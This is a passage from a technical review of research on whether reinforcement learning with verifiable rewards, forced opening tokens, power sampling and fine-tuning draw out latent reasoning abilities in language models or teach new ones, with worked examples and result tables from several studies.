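Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. When every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a group of G answers is useful only if it contains both successes and failures, which has a probability of

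1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

when each answer is right with probability p. In groups of eight, a problem with a 10% success rate gives a useful group 57% of the time. At 1% this falls to 8%, and at 0.1% to 0.8%. A model might still improve on a problem it never solves because of what it learns from other problems, but the problem itself contributes nothing.

Cai and colleagues tried to get past this limit by giving models solutions to problems they rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they identified these problems by sampling 256 answers per problem, fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of them, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a test problem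 in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved the problem at least once in 226 of those cases.

Because the method includes written solutions, the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone can widen a model's range. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68% for the base version of that model on four years of AIME problems. Perhaps many of the starting models' answers hit the length limit or came in a format the grader couldn't read. If so, a few dozen well-formatted examples could fix this and raise pass@256 without teaching any mathematics.

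### Shrinkage first and expansion later

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that both sides are describing the same process at different stages. They analyse the scores that a network converts into probabilities for its next token. The expected change in the score of token v after one training step simplifies to

η · π(v) · [A(v) − Ā],

where η is the size of the step, π(v) is the token's current probability, A(v) is its advantage, and Ā is the average advantage of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A rare token thus changes slowly even when it is very good.

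Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. It chooses the first 50% of the time, the second 1% and the third 49%. The first leads to the right answer half the time, the second always and the third never, so the average success rate is 26%. Training changes their scores in proportion to 0.12 for the first, 0.007 for the second and −0.13 for the third. The first therefore gains at the expense of the third, while the second, which is the best, hardly changes. Once the first has reached 97%, with the second at 2% and the third at 1%, the average success rate is 50.5%. The first is now slightly worse than average, so it starts to decline while the second grows. Training therefore narrows the model's range early on but may widen it if continued for longer.

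The second stage occurs only if the rare way is better than the common one, not just as good, and the model sometimes samples it. The derivation covers a single token and the demonstration uses three possible actions, so it is unclear whether long solutions behave this way. In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 was still falling at step 450. That may be too early for the second stage, but the theory doesn't specify a step by which it should start.

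In their experiments on real models, Yao and colleagues compared algorithms instead of following one run from shrinkage to expansion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO and with a variant that learns only from answers with a negative advantage, which leaves the model free to spread probability over all other answers. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 46.7% for both the base model and ordinary GRPO, and 66.7% for the variant, a difference of six problems. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 66.7% to 73.3% but lowered it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 100% to 90.6%, so here too the narrowing was not universal. With at most ten options per question, 256 varied guesses will nearly always include the right one, so the drop on MMLU-Pro mainly shows that the trained model varied its answers less.

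### Whole solutions and separate skills

Some of the disagreement goes away once studies report what the model could do before training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests measuring full-solution support and primitive coverage. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces complete correct solutions in a feasible number of samples. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each component skill when each is tested separately, with the weakest skill setting the score. Together, these measures distinguish three regimes, which long multiplication can illustrate.

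A model that sometimes gets 34 × 27 right is in the amplification regime, where training only has to make its successes more frequent. A model that can multiply single digits, shift them into the right columns and add, but never completes the whole procedure, is composition-limited. A model that can't multiply single digits is acquisition-limited and needs other training first. If a model solves whole problems without the supposed components, then probably either the researcher has chosen the wrong components or the model is using a shortcut.

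Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so that 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so that 12345 becomes 42345. Three small models learned each operation separately and performed it almost perfectly. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations that included both. Some copies of the models also received 100 examples of such sequences before all copies went through the same reinforcement learning.

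| Model | Example sequences seen | pass@64 before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18% | 6% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63% | 55% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7% | 5% | 31% |

Mastering the parts was evidently not enough. Without example sequences, none of the three models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, and reinforcement learning helped only Gemma. The likely reason, which Qu found in the training logs, is that Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning began. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on, even though Gemma had solved none of the test problems in 9,600 attempts.

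This makes it hard to say whether Gemma already had the ability. With a budget of 10,000 attempts it seemed composition-limited, but with a larger budget it was a very weak case of amplification. This is almost a literal example of Li and Liu's point that the boundary between elicitation and creation depends on the budget. The other two models are clearer cases, because this amount of reinforcement learning could not turn their mastery of the parts into the combined skill.

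Testing each operation separately can miss an ability that a model sometimes uses in full solutions. Some copies of the model learned the second operation only from 300 example sequences, never on its own. They failed almost every separate test of it but occasionally used it correctly in a full solution, and reinforcement learning then raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage has not yet been shown to predict anything that full-solution support doesn't.

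### The tokens that reinforcement learning changes

If RLVR mostly redirects a base model, its effect might come from a small number of token choices. Zhang and colleagues looked for these choices using Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy they had trained with GRPO, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They ran both models side by side on the same unfinished answer, sampling from the base model as usual when the two models' most likely next tokens agreed and using the trained model's token when they differed.

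The models differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the trained model's gain. These tokens also changed what the base model wrote between them. Its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the trained model's length.

Simpler interventions did much less. Making the base model's likeliest solutions even more likely did not consistently improve AIME results, so the training must have done more than reinforce solutions that were already likely. Forcing only the trained model's usual opening word recovered about a third of the gain, and other researchers have found that a short fixed opening can recover more. Using the base model's most likely token at later points where the two models differed, after the same opening, brought pass@1 to 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" at set places,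 to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut it to 4.5%. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

The phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle is accurate only relative to the length of an answer, since four per cent of 6,200 tokens is about 250 choices. The trained model makes each choice with access to the unfinished solution. As with the patched components in earlier experiments, the help comes from a network with more training. The result shows that the base model can write most of a good solution if something else guides it at the right points, but not that it could guide itself.

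The mixture also solved more problems at k = 256: 67.5%, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only the lead over the trained model is statistically significant, though the lead over the base model falls just short. Higher accuracy therefore does not seem to require the loss of range that often comes with RLVR. The mixture must run two models for every token, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to study the gain, not as a practical method.

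### Rare successes without a checker

Pass@k doesn't measure whether anyone could tell which answer is right. A user with a reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a program, can use an answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts, but will need about 1,000 attempts to get it. An imperfect checker may not help much. At that rate, one that accepts 1% of wrong answers will pass about ten of them for every right one.

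Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model had at least one right answer in 16 attempts for 30% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only 17%. The trained model got 19% right with a single attempt. Voting doesn't help when the right answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, because some wrong answer will almost certainly appear more often. Such an ability is useful mainly when someone can recognise the right answer or a training process can reward it.

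### Finished models and earlier checkpoints

These studies compare fully pretrained models with further-trained versions of them, so they give only indirect evidence of when abilities emerge during pretraining. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts may have gained that ability early or late in pretraining. RLVR, like fine-tuning, may teach a skill outright, so its success on a checkpoint would be weak evidence that the checkpoint already had the skill unless the checkpoint's own samples included valid solutions.

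Qu cites a more direct experiment in which Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to intermediate pretraining checkpoints. The training substantially improved reasoning even at fairly early checkpoints, and could raise scores at large k as well as pass@1. To find when an ability emerges using this approach, researchers would need to measure, at every checkpoint, pass@1, pass@k with a check of the reasoning, and pass@1 after the same short course of reinforcement learning.

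## Prompts and opening words that bring out hidden abilities

Repeated sampling can find a good answer that a model rarely produces. A well-chosen prompt can make that answer common immediately, and it can't teach the model anything permanent because it doesn't change the parameters. A prompt can still supply information, as worked examples do, so the most interesting cases are those where the added text is very short and unrelated to the task.

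### Asking for the steps

In 2022, researchers created BIG-Bench Hard from 23 tasks in the BIG-Bench collection on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists GPT-3 and Google's PaLM among the models that fell short on these tasks when asked directly. The set became a natural test for chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, usually by showing it a few solved examples.

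*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the model is large, the problem takes several steps, and plain prompting improves little as models grow. The largest arithmetic gain came from the biggest PaLM model on GSM8K, which met all three conditions. Large gains where plain prompting shows little progress are what one would expect if the models had an ability that plain prompting did not bring out.

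The extra computation that written steps provide could also explain the gains, as could shortcuts in some of the tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that in a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever three commands of one type appear. Solved examples might draw a model's attention to such patterns. They probably don't teach it sound reasoning, since examples with invalid logic can help about as much, as the title of *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* indicates.

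Part of what solved examples contribute can be stored as a single list of numbers. In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran 16 solved examples through a model and saved its internal state at the end of the prompt. They later doubled that state and added it to one layer while the model answered a new question without examples. States saved from mathematics tasks raised the mathematics score of Mistral, an open model, from 2.6% to 21.3%. The saved state can hold little about the new question, so it probably conveys what kind of task and answer the researchers want.

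### Sampling differently from an unchanged model

A base model that doesn't reason step by step when its answer starts with the most likely token can do so when the answer starts with a different one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) tested this on PaLM-2 Large after pretraining. The researchers started answers with the model's second, third or a later choice of first token, then used the most likely token at every later step. Many of these answers contained step-by-step reasoning, even though the prompt hadn't asked for it. The model was also more confident in its final answer when it had written out steps, so the researchers could use its confidence to choose among the answers.

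Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, work with the probabilities of whole answers. If the model gives answer y a probability p(y), their method, power sampling, aims to draw it with a probability proportional to

p(y)^α, with α greater than 1,

which makes likely answers likelier still. This differs from lowering the temperature. Suppose a model begins with "Let" 40% of the time and always finishes the same way, and begins with "The" 60% of the time and then picks one of three endings at random. The four possible answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With α = 2, their weights are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so power sampling begins with "Let" 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature by the corresponding amount sharpens each token separately. It compares 0.4² with 0.6², and "Let" drops to 31%. Power sampling thus favours a first token that leads to one very likely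 answer over a token that leads to many unlikely ones.

Nobody can compute the weights of all possible answers, so the sampler approximates them. It generates a draft, regenerates the text from a random position onward, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare. It repeats this many times as the answer grows.

Power sampling uses no training, answer key or hint, so any gain has to come from the probabilities the model already assigns. Karan and Du report that it nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and beat it on programming problems. Zhang and colleagues later found smaller gains on three other base models, with MATH-500 scores rising by two to four points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The method also did not widen the range of problems solved. Over eight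 runs, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 without it. On the harder AIME problems, the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%, so the 8,192-token limit may have hurt the method's performance.

*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of power sampling that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons, so speed needn't be an obstacle. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that power sampling differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. If a few choices matter that much, forcing the right one might be enough to bring out a hidden ability.

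### Two tokens at the start of the answer

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the very first choice. They split the probability of an answer into two factors,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c),

where x is the prompt, c is the first one or two tokens of the answer and y is the rest. The first factor is how often the model opens with c. The second describes what it writes after that opening. A model may therefore fail because it continues badly, or because it rarely opens in the way that leads to a good continuation. To measure the second factor alone, Wang and colleagues typed the opening into the answer themselves and let the model go on from there.

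The idea came from a pattern in ordinary answers. The main prompt doesn't end with a full stop, so Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, usually begins its answer with one. Its MATH-500 answers were right 72% of the time when a blank line followed the full stop, and 25% of the time when a single line break did. The gap was also 47 percentage points on the 340 problems where both openings occurred, so easier problems don't explain it.

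To find good openings without an answer key, they began with the 20 that the model itself found likeliest on 30 practice problems. They sampled 16 answers per problem after each opening and measured disagreement by the entropy

H = −Σ q(a) · log₂ q(a),

where q(a) is the share of the 16 answers that end in a. Sixteen identical answers give 0 bits, and an even split between two gives 1 bit. The search picks the opening with the lowest average. For Olmo-3-7B it picked a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", with 0.44 bits against 1.46 for unforced answers. For Qwen3-14B it picked "Alright" and a comma. Each model then used its one opening on every test.

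| Model and test | Base model | With forced opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, programming | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, programming | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

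The forced opening contains no instruction and no hint about any problem. Olmo's prompt already asked for a step-by-step solution, so the base model was failing to follow a plain request that it could often carry out. Its pass@16 on MATH-500 was 94% without the forced opening and 95% with it, so the opening improved almost entirely the model's reliability there. On AIME, the opening recovered only about half of the improvement Olmo got from reinforcement learning.

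Luck can't account for a rise of 36 points that carries over from 30 practice problems to 500 others and to programming, although anyone who tries enough prompts will find one that beats the default by chance. The search sampled 9,600 answers for each model and prompt. Ten openings with randomly chosen tokens scored between 27% and 47% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues also tested 500 two-token openings directly, and the best reached 78.4%, barely above the one they had selected. A separate prompt-writing system, which did receive feedback on correctness, produced the more sensible "Let's analyze the problem carefully" and reached 67%.

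Length does not explain the gain either, although the average answer grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Some other openings produced answers twice as long as those starting with "Okay", but scored below the ordinary base model. When the researchers cut all answers off at the same length, those with the forced opening scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Matching one answer with the forced opening took a vote among nine ordinary answers, which used 6.7 times as many tokens.

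The position of the cue matters a great deal. In another test, accuracy was about 70% when "Okay" began the first or second paragraph, but between 23% and 30% when it began the third to sixth, below the 38% the model scored without it. By then the model is presumably already producing a different kind of answer.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Wang and colleagues then asked which of the two factors reinforcement learning improves. Training for 300 steps raised the probability of the selected opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo-3-7B and from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most for the first two tokens. After those tokens, the predictions mostly matched when both models were given the same text.

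The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which one copy of Olmo-3-7B began the answer and another finished it. The handover came two tokens after the first blank line.

| Who begins | Who finishes | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Trained | 43.7% |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1% |
| Trained | Base | 77.7% |

Nearly all of the trained model's gain over the base model depended on the opening words. When the trained model had to continue an opening written by the base model, it did hardly better than the base model.

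This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that their trained model's usual first word, "Alright", recovers only about a third of the gain on AIME problems. Problem difficulty probably explains much of the difference. An opening is enough for problems the model can usually solve once it starts working through them. Competition problems leave more room for later mistakes, and small differences between two models can add up over thousands of tokens. On the easier MATH-500, "To determine", the opening Wang and colleagues selected for Qwen3-4B, recovered about four-fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning.

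The trained models also had hidden abilities. A larger one, Olmo-3-32B, scored 90% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training but 54% with a differently worded prompt. Forcing the model to start its answer with the useful opening raised the second score to 92%. So reinforcement learning had linked that opening to the training prompt but left its link to other prompts weak.

### How "chicken" became a cue

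The word "Okay" has little meaning of its own, so its effect must come from the text the model was trained on. Developers often end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Olmo's mixture includes reasoning traces, which are machine-written solutions with lengthy reasoning, and 83% of these traces begin with "Okay".

To test whether this pairing matters, Wang and colleagues took Olmo-3-7B from before mid-training and repeated the first 10 billion tokens of that stage on three versions of the text. The first was the original. The second replaced every "okay" with "chicken". The third made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The table gives each model's MATH-500 scores when the researchers forced its response to begin with a blank line and one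 of three words, or forced nothing.

| Forced word | Original text | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Okay" also marks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

When an answer to an algebraic factoring problem began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text went on to invent a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the first edited version wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and factored it correctly, though it still used "chicken" to mean the bird in ordinary sentences. The effect lasted through a full mid-training run of 100 billion tokens, after which answers beginning with "Chicken" scored 77%, compared with 18% without the edit.

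These edits separate the ability from the means of eliciting it more cleanly than anything else in this literature. The last model could evidently still do the mathematics, since it scored 40% when made to start with "Chicken", yet it scored almost nothing when made to start with "Okay". Scores also rose without a forced opening word, and the researchers don't know why.

The same method works on instructions. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training text, the score for "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, close to the 15% for "Think step by step". An instruction to reason may therefore work partly because similar words came before reasoning in the training text, regardless of what those words mean.

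"Hmm" opens only 13 of about 149,000 traces but works nearly as well as "Okay", so its effect needs a different explanation. The model may have learned from ordinary text that the two words begin similar passages. If so, part of the connection between "Hmm" and the hidden ability formed before mid-training.

### Earlier checkpoints

Wang and colleagues checked this by making earlier checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models begin their answers with "Okay". The opening already improved both models' MATH-500 accuracy by the end of pretraining, and the advantage grew during mid-training. In the image experiment, however, further training usually closed the gap between strong and naive prompting.

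The 7-billion-parameter model's most likely continuation of the opening also changed, from "Okay, so I'm not sure" after pretraining alone to "Okay, let's see" after 10 billion tokens of mid-training.

Mid-training raised Olmo-3-7B's score both with and without "Okay" as a forced opening. After the short run on the original text, the model scored 14% without a forced opening and 32% with "Okay". After the full 100 billion tokens, it scored 47% and 75% under the same length limit. The comparison is imperfect because the short run ended while the learning rate was still high, which tends to depress scores. Still, the score after "Okay" more than doubled, whereas it would have stayed about the same if mid-training had only linked the prompt to an ability the model already had. This suggests that mid-training improved the model's mathematics, or at least its habit of working through a problem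 to the end.

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI gave 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 models questions from six tests. Each question came with reasoning that contained planted errors and led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait," for the model to continue from. In 231 of the 240 combinations of test and checkpoint, the model reached the right answer at least once. One checkpoint trained on only 198 billion tokens wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected a count. Without such a prompt, models rarely reflect on their own work. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model did so in about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500.

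One success per test is a low bar, though, when a test has up to 9,000 questions. The planted reasoning is also mostly correct, so it gives away much of the solution. A right answer counts as reflection even if the model never mentions an error. "Wait," also signals a mistake, because it always follows one. A stricter test would also add it to correct reasoning and count how often the model abandons a right answer. This is a concern because when Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" into Qwen3-4B-Base's own AIME solutions wherever it was among the five likeliest tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

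The most useful part of the Essential AI study splits accuracy in much the same way as Wang and colleagues do. Accuracy after "Wait," is close to

e · A + (1 − e) · B,

where e is how often the model openly acknowledges an error, A is its accuracy after the stronger phrase "Wait, I made a mistake", and B is the accuracy it reaches without a trigger or any open acknowledgement. If a checkpoint acknowledges an error 30% of the time, with A at 60% and B at 10%, its accuracy is 25%. A fully formed but hidden ability would have a high A early on, while e caught up later. The researchers found that e rises with pretraining, but they describe the ability to correct errors as appearing early and improving steadily, which doesn't resemble the sharp onset in the image networks.

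The order reversed on one test when the models had to correct their own mistakes. The test asks for an input that makes a program produce a given output, and during training the models learned to express doubt about their answers well before they learned to fix them.

### Whether mid-training supplied the ability

One could object to Wang and colleagues' interpretation that Olmo learned both to reason and to begin with "Okay" from the same mid-training documents, so the forced opening would merely lead it to reproduce what it learned from them. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this objection. With the main prompt, none of the openings they tried raised its MATH-500 score above 2%, and with four worked examples, the openings lowered its score from 19%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama's training text may have paired such openings with reasoning less often.

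The reply is probably only partly right, because it doesn't explain why "Okay" helped before mid-training. An experiment on another model, SmolLM3-3B, also suggests that the traces are only one source of the ability. When the researchers raised the share of traces in that model's last training stage from 0.55% to 10%, accuracy after "Okay" rose only from 19% to 25%, although many answers hit the length limit. The edits reworded the traces and changed their share but never removed them, so a better test would be to remove them and then make the model start its answers with "Okay".

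The prediction that a small change to the input is enough holds up well for the finished base models on problems of moderate difficulty. The evidence from earlier checkpoints is weaker. It is also harder to interpret, because the researchers selected the opening "Okay" on the finished model and used it throughout. An early checkpoint may respond better to a different opening, so it might have been possible to elicit the ability earlier than these curves suggest. Testing this would require repeating the search at every checkpoint and allowing plain prompts the same number of tries.

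## Fine-tuning small models and early checkpoints

The most direct way to test whether a capability appears before prompting can reliably elicit it is to fine-tune models on a task they fail when prompted, and see how weak a model can be and still succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They wanted to predict how much better models must become before prompting works on a task where every current model scores at chance. They found that fine-tuned models begin to score above chance at a weaker level of model than prompted ones do, and that the size of this gap depends on the amount of fine-tuning data.

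### The same loss with and without fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using a series of checkpoints for each size. They used four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The prompts contained five to seven solved examples, which is somewhat more help than naive prompting gives. They fine-tuned all of each model's parameters, and for GSM8K the training examples included written solutions.

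With prompting, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints stayed at or near chance on all four tests, while the two larger models rose above chance before training ended. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise in weaker models, those with higher pretraining loss. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the threshold for prompted performance remained when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer, so coarse scoring doesn't explain it.

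Models of different sizes with the same loss also scored about the same after fine-tuning, as Du and colleagues had found for prompting.

However, a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on a different mixture of text, began to score above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.32, compared with 2.23 for the first, with both losses measured on the same outside text. At the same loss, the second series had evidently learned more of what MMLU requires.

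### The hinge and its elbow

To locate an onset, Snell and colleagues fitted each set of scores with a hinge, a line that is flat up to a point and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the floor, the score of a model that can't do the task. E is the elbow, the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises as the loss falls further. Suppose B is 25%, E is 1.8 and A is 100 points per unit of loss. A model with a loss of 1.9 hasn't reached the elbow and scores 25%, while one with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%. If fine-tuning moves the elbow to 2.1, the model with a loss of 1.9 scores 45%.

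An onset in this sense is where scores begin to leave the floor, which is a much weaker standard than reliable success.

Snell and colleagues then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on random portions of the training data, sometimes only a few hundred examples. More data moved the elbow further towards weak models. They described the movement with what they call an emergence law,

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C,

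where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. C is the elbow for a single example, since log 1 is zero. The number k sets how strongly extra data moves the elbow, and a sets whether each further tenfold increase in data moves it by more than the last. With the invented values k = 0.01, a = 2 and C = 1.8, the elbow lies at 2.01 for 100 examples, 2.28 for 1,000 and 2.65 for 10,000.

To forecast the onset for prompting, the method sets D in the law to the number of examples in the prompt. With five examples, the predicted onset is an elbow of 1.83 in this case. This treats a five-example prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on five examples. Nothing in the theory of either method requires this equivalence, but the forecasts turned out well.

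### How good the forecasts are

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and used the larger models to find the true elbows. They also repeated the fits without the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method can predict. The last column shows the training compute of the first model past the elbow divided by that of the best model in the earliest successful fit.

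| Test | Predicted elbow | True elbow | Error | Computation ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

All four errors are below 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the researchers' limit for a success. That limit is fairly generous, since by their reading of Meta's published curves, the LLaMA 2 models with 13 billion and 34 billion parameters differ in loss by 0.1 nats.

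The method is also fragile. For each amount of data, the researchers drew two random samples of examples. All four forecasts still succeeded using only the second sample, but three failed using only the first, and the one for CommonsenseQA was off by 1.56 nats, too large an error to be useful. The figure of 3.9 for GSM8K is based on a success with an early set of checkpoints, even though a fit with one more checkpoint narrowly failed.

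They also tried a harder test, the programming benchmark APPS. When prompted, the largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems. Fine-tuning moved the elbow here too, and the law predicted that prompting would begin to work at about 325 billion parameters. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the prediction.

### Changes that move the elbow and changes that don't

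In an appendix, Snell and colleagues tested which kinds of help move the elbow on MMLU. Removing the five solved examples from the prompt made no real difference. Prefix tuning raised the scores of models already past the elbow but did not move the elbow. This method leaves the network's parameters unchanged and trains a few vectors (eight in this case) that come before the question and act like a prompt.

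Even at rank 1, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) moved the elbow about as far as full fine-tuning did. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains an addition to it, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. The rank is the width of the narrow matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-1 update has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

This counts against the prediction, drawn from the image experiment, that a small change to the input is enough to bring out a latent capability. It doesn't necessarily contradict the success of forced opening words, because Olmo-3-7B could already solve many of the problems without them. It was therefore well past its elbow, and prefix tuning also helped models past that point. Changes to the input seem to make an existing ability more reliable but don't seem to help a model still performing at floor level.

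But the negative result may partly reflect how hard prefixes are to train. Longer prefixes made training unstable, and the researchers did not try prompts with hundreds of examples.

### An elbow that stays and an elbow that slides

Fine-tuned models still have an elbow, a level of pretraining below which a given set of examples raises the score no higher than trivial patterns can. For example, always giving the most common answer in GSM8K's training set scores 2.6%. Pretraining must therefore provide part of the ability before the examples can help, and the checkpoints that respond to fine-tuning have that part while their prompted scores are still flat.

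The elbow moves as fine-tuning data increases, which is a problem for the idea of a single hidden onset. If a network became able to answer exam questions when its loss reached 2.1, and fine-tuning only brought the ability out, more data might move the elbow up to 2.1, but no amount of light training should move it past that point. Snell and colleagues found no such limit. With all the CoLA training data, the elbow moved beyond the earliest checkpoint they tested, taken 10 billion tokens into a trillion-token run. Since the training worked even on so early a checkpoint, the most natural explanation is that the examples taught most of the task.

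Partial teaching fits this pattern better. Pretraining builds some of what a task needs, fine-tuning supplies the rest, and a weaker model needs more examples because it is missing more. On this view, the point at which the 3-billion-parameter model became able to do GSM8K is defined only for a given number of fine-tuning examples, such as 500 or 5,000.

The law itself is weak support for this because its formula has no ceiling. It implies that enough data would move the elbow to any loss, even that of an untrained network. The researchers compared it only with an ordinary power law in D, which also has no ceiling, and a curve that levels off might fit the same points. They leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a latent capability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, also treats the question as unsettled.

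Some details of the tests probably exaggerate the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. MMLU has no ordinary training set, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on its test questions and scored them on its validation questions. The scored questions were new to the models but came from the same exams, so the training may have taught relevant facts as well as the task. Fine-tuning also teaches the answer format, which a weak model may not pick up from five examples in a prompt. OpenLLaMA dates from 2023, and developers now put many more worked solutions into the later stages of pretraining, which may bring the onset for prompting forward and leave less for fine-tuning to add.

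### Progress that prompting misses

Holding the amount of fine-tuning fixed makes it easier to see what pretraining contributes. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, on 6,000 examples of each of four tasks. One was MNLI, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They compared the results with those from prompting the same checkpoints with four solved examples.

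MNLI scores stayed flat throughout pretraining when the model was prompted, but not when it was fine-tuned. On the tests where prompted scores never improved, fine-tuning added an average of 0.06 at step 1,000 (on a scale from 0 to 1), 0.15 at step 18,000 and 0.29 at step 342,000, after which the gain stayed between 0.26 and 0.30. The paper says at one point that earlier checkpoints gain more, but its table shows the opposite for these tests.

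So the model kept improving at something relevant to MNLI for hundreds of thousands of steps without any sign of it in the prompted score. Sun and Dredze conclude that the model learns important information that it can't express without fine-tuning. Their results could also mean that a later checkpoint just learns more from the same 6,000 examples. A model with a larger vocabulary and better grammar would probably learn any task about sentences faster, even one it had no hidden skill in.

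Answer format accounts for part of the gap. The final checkpoint scored 0% on MNLI when it had to write the label, 33% when the researchers took the label it gave the highest probability, and 79% after fine-tuning. Guessing would also score about 33%, so the model needed to learn more than which words to write, which may have included how the task uses its labels. On RTE, a similar test, the base model scored 24%, which is worse than guessing and suggests a bias towards particular labels rather than ignorance alone.

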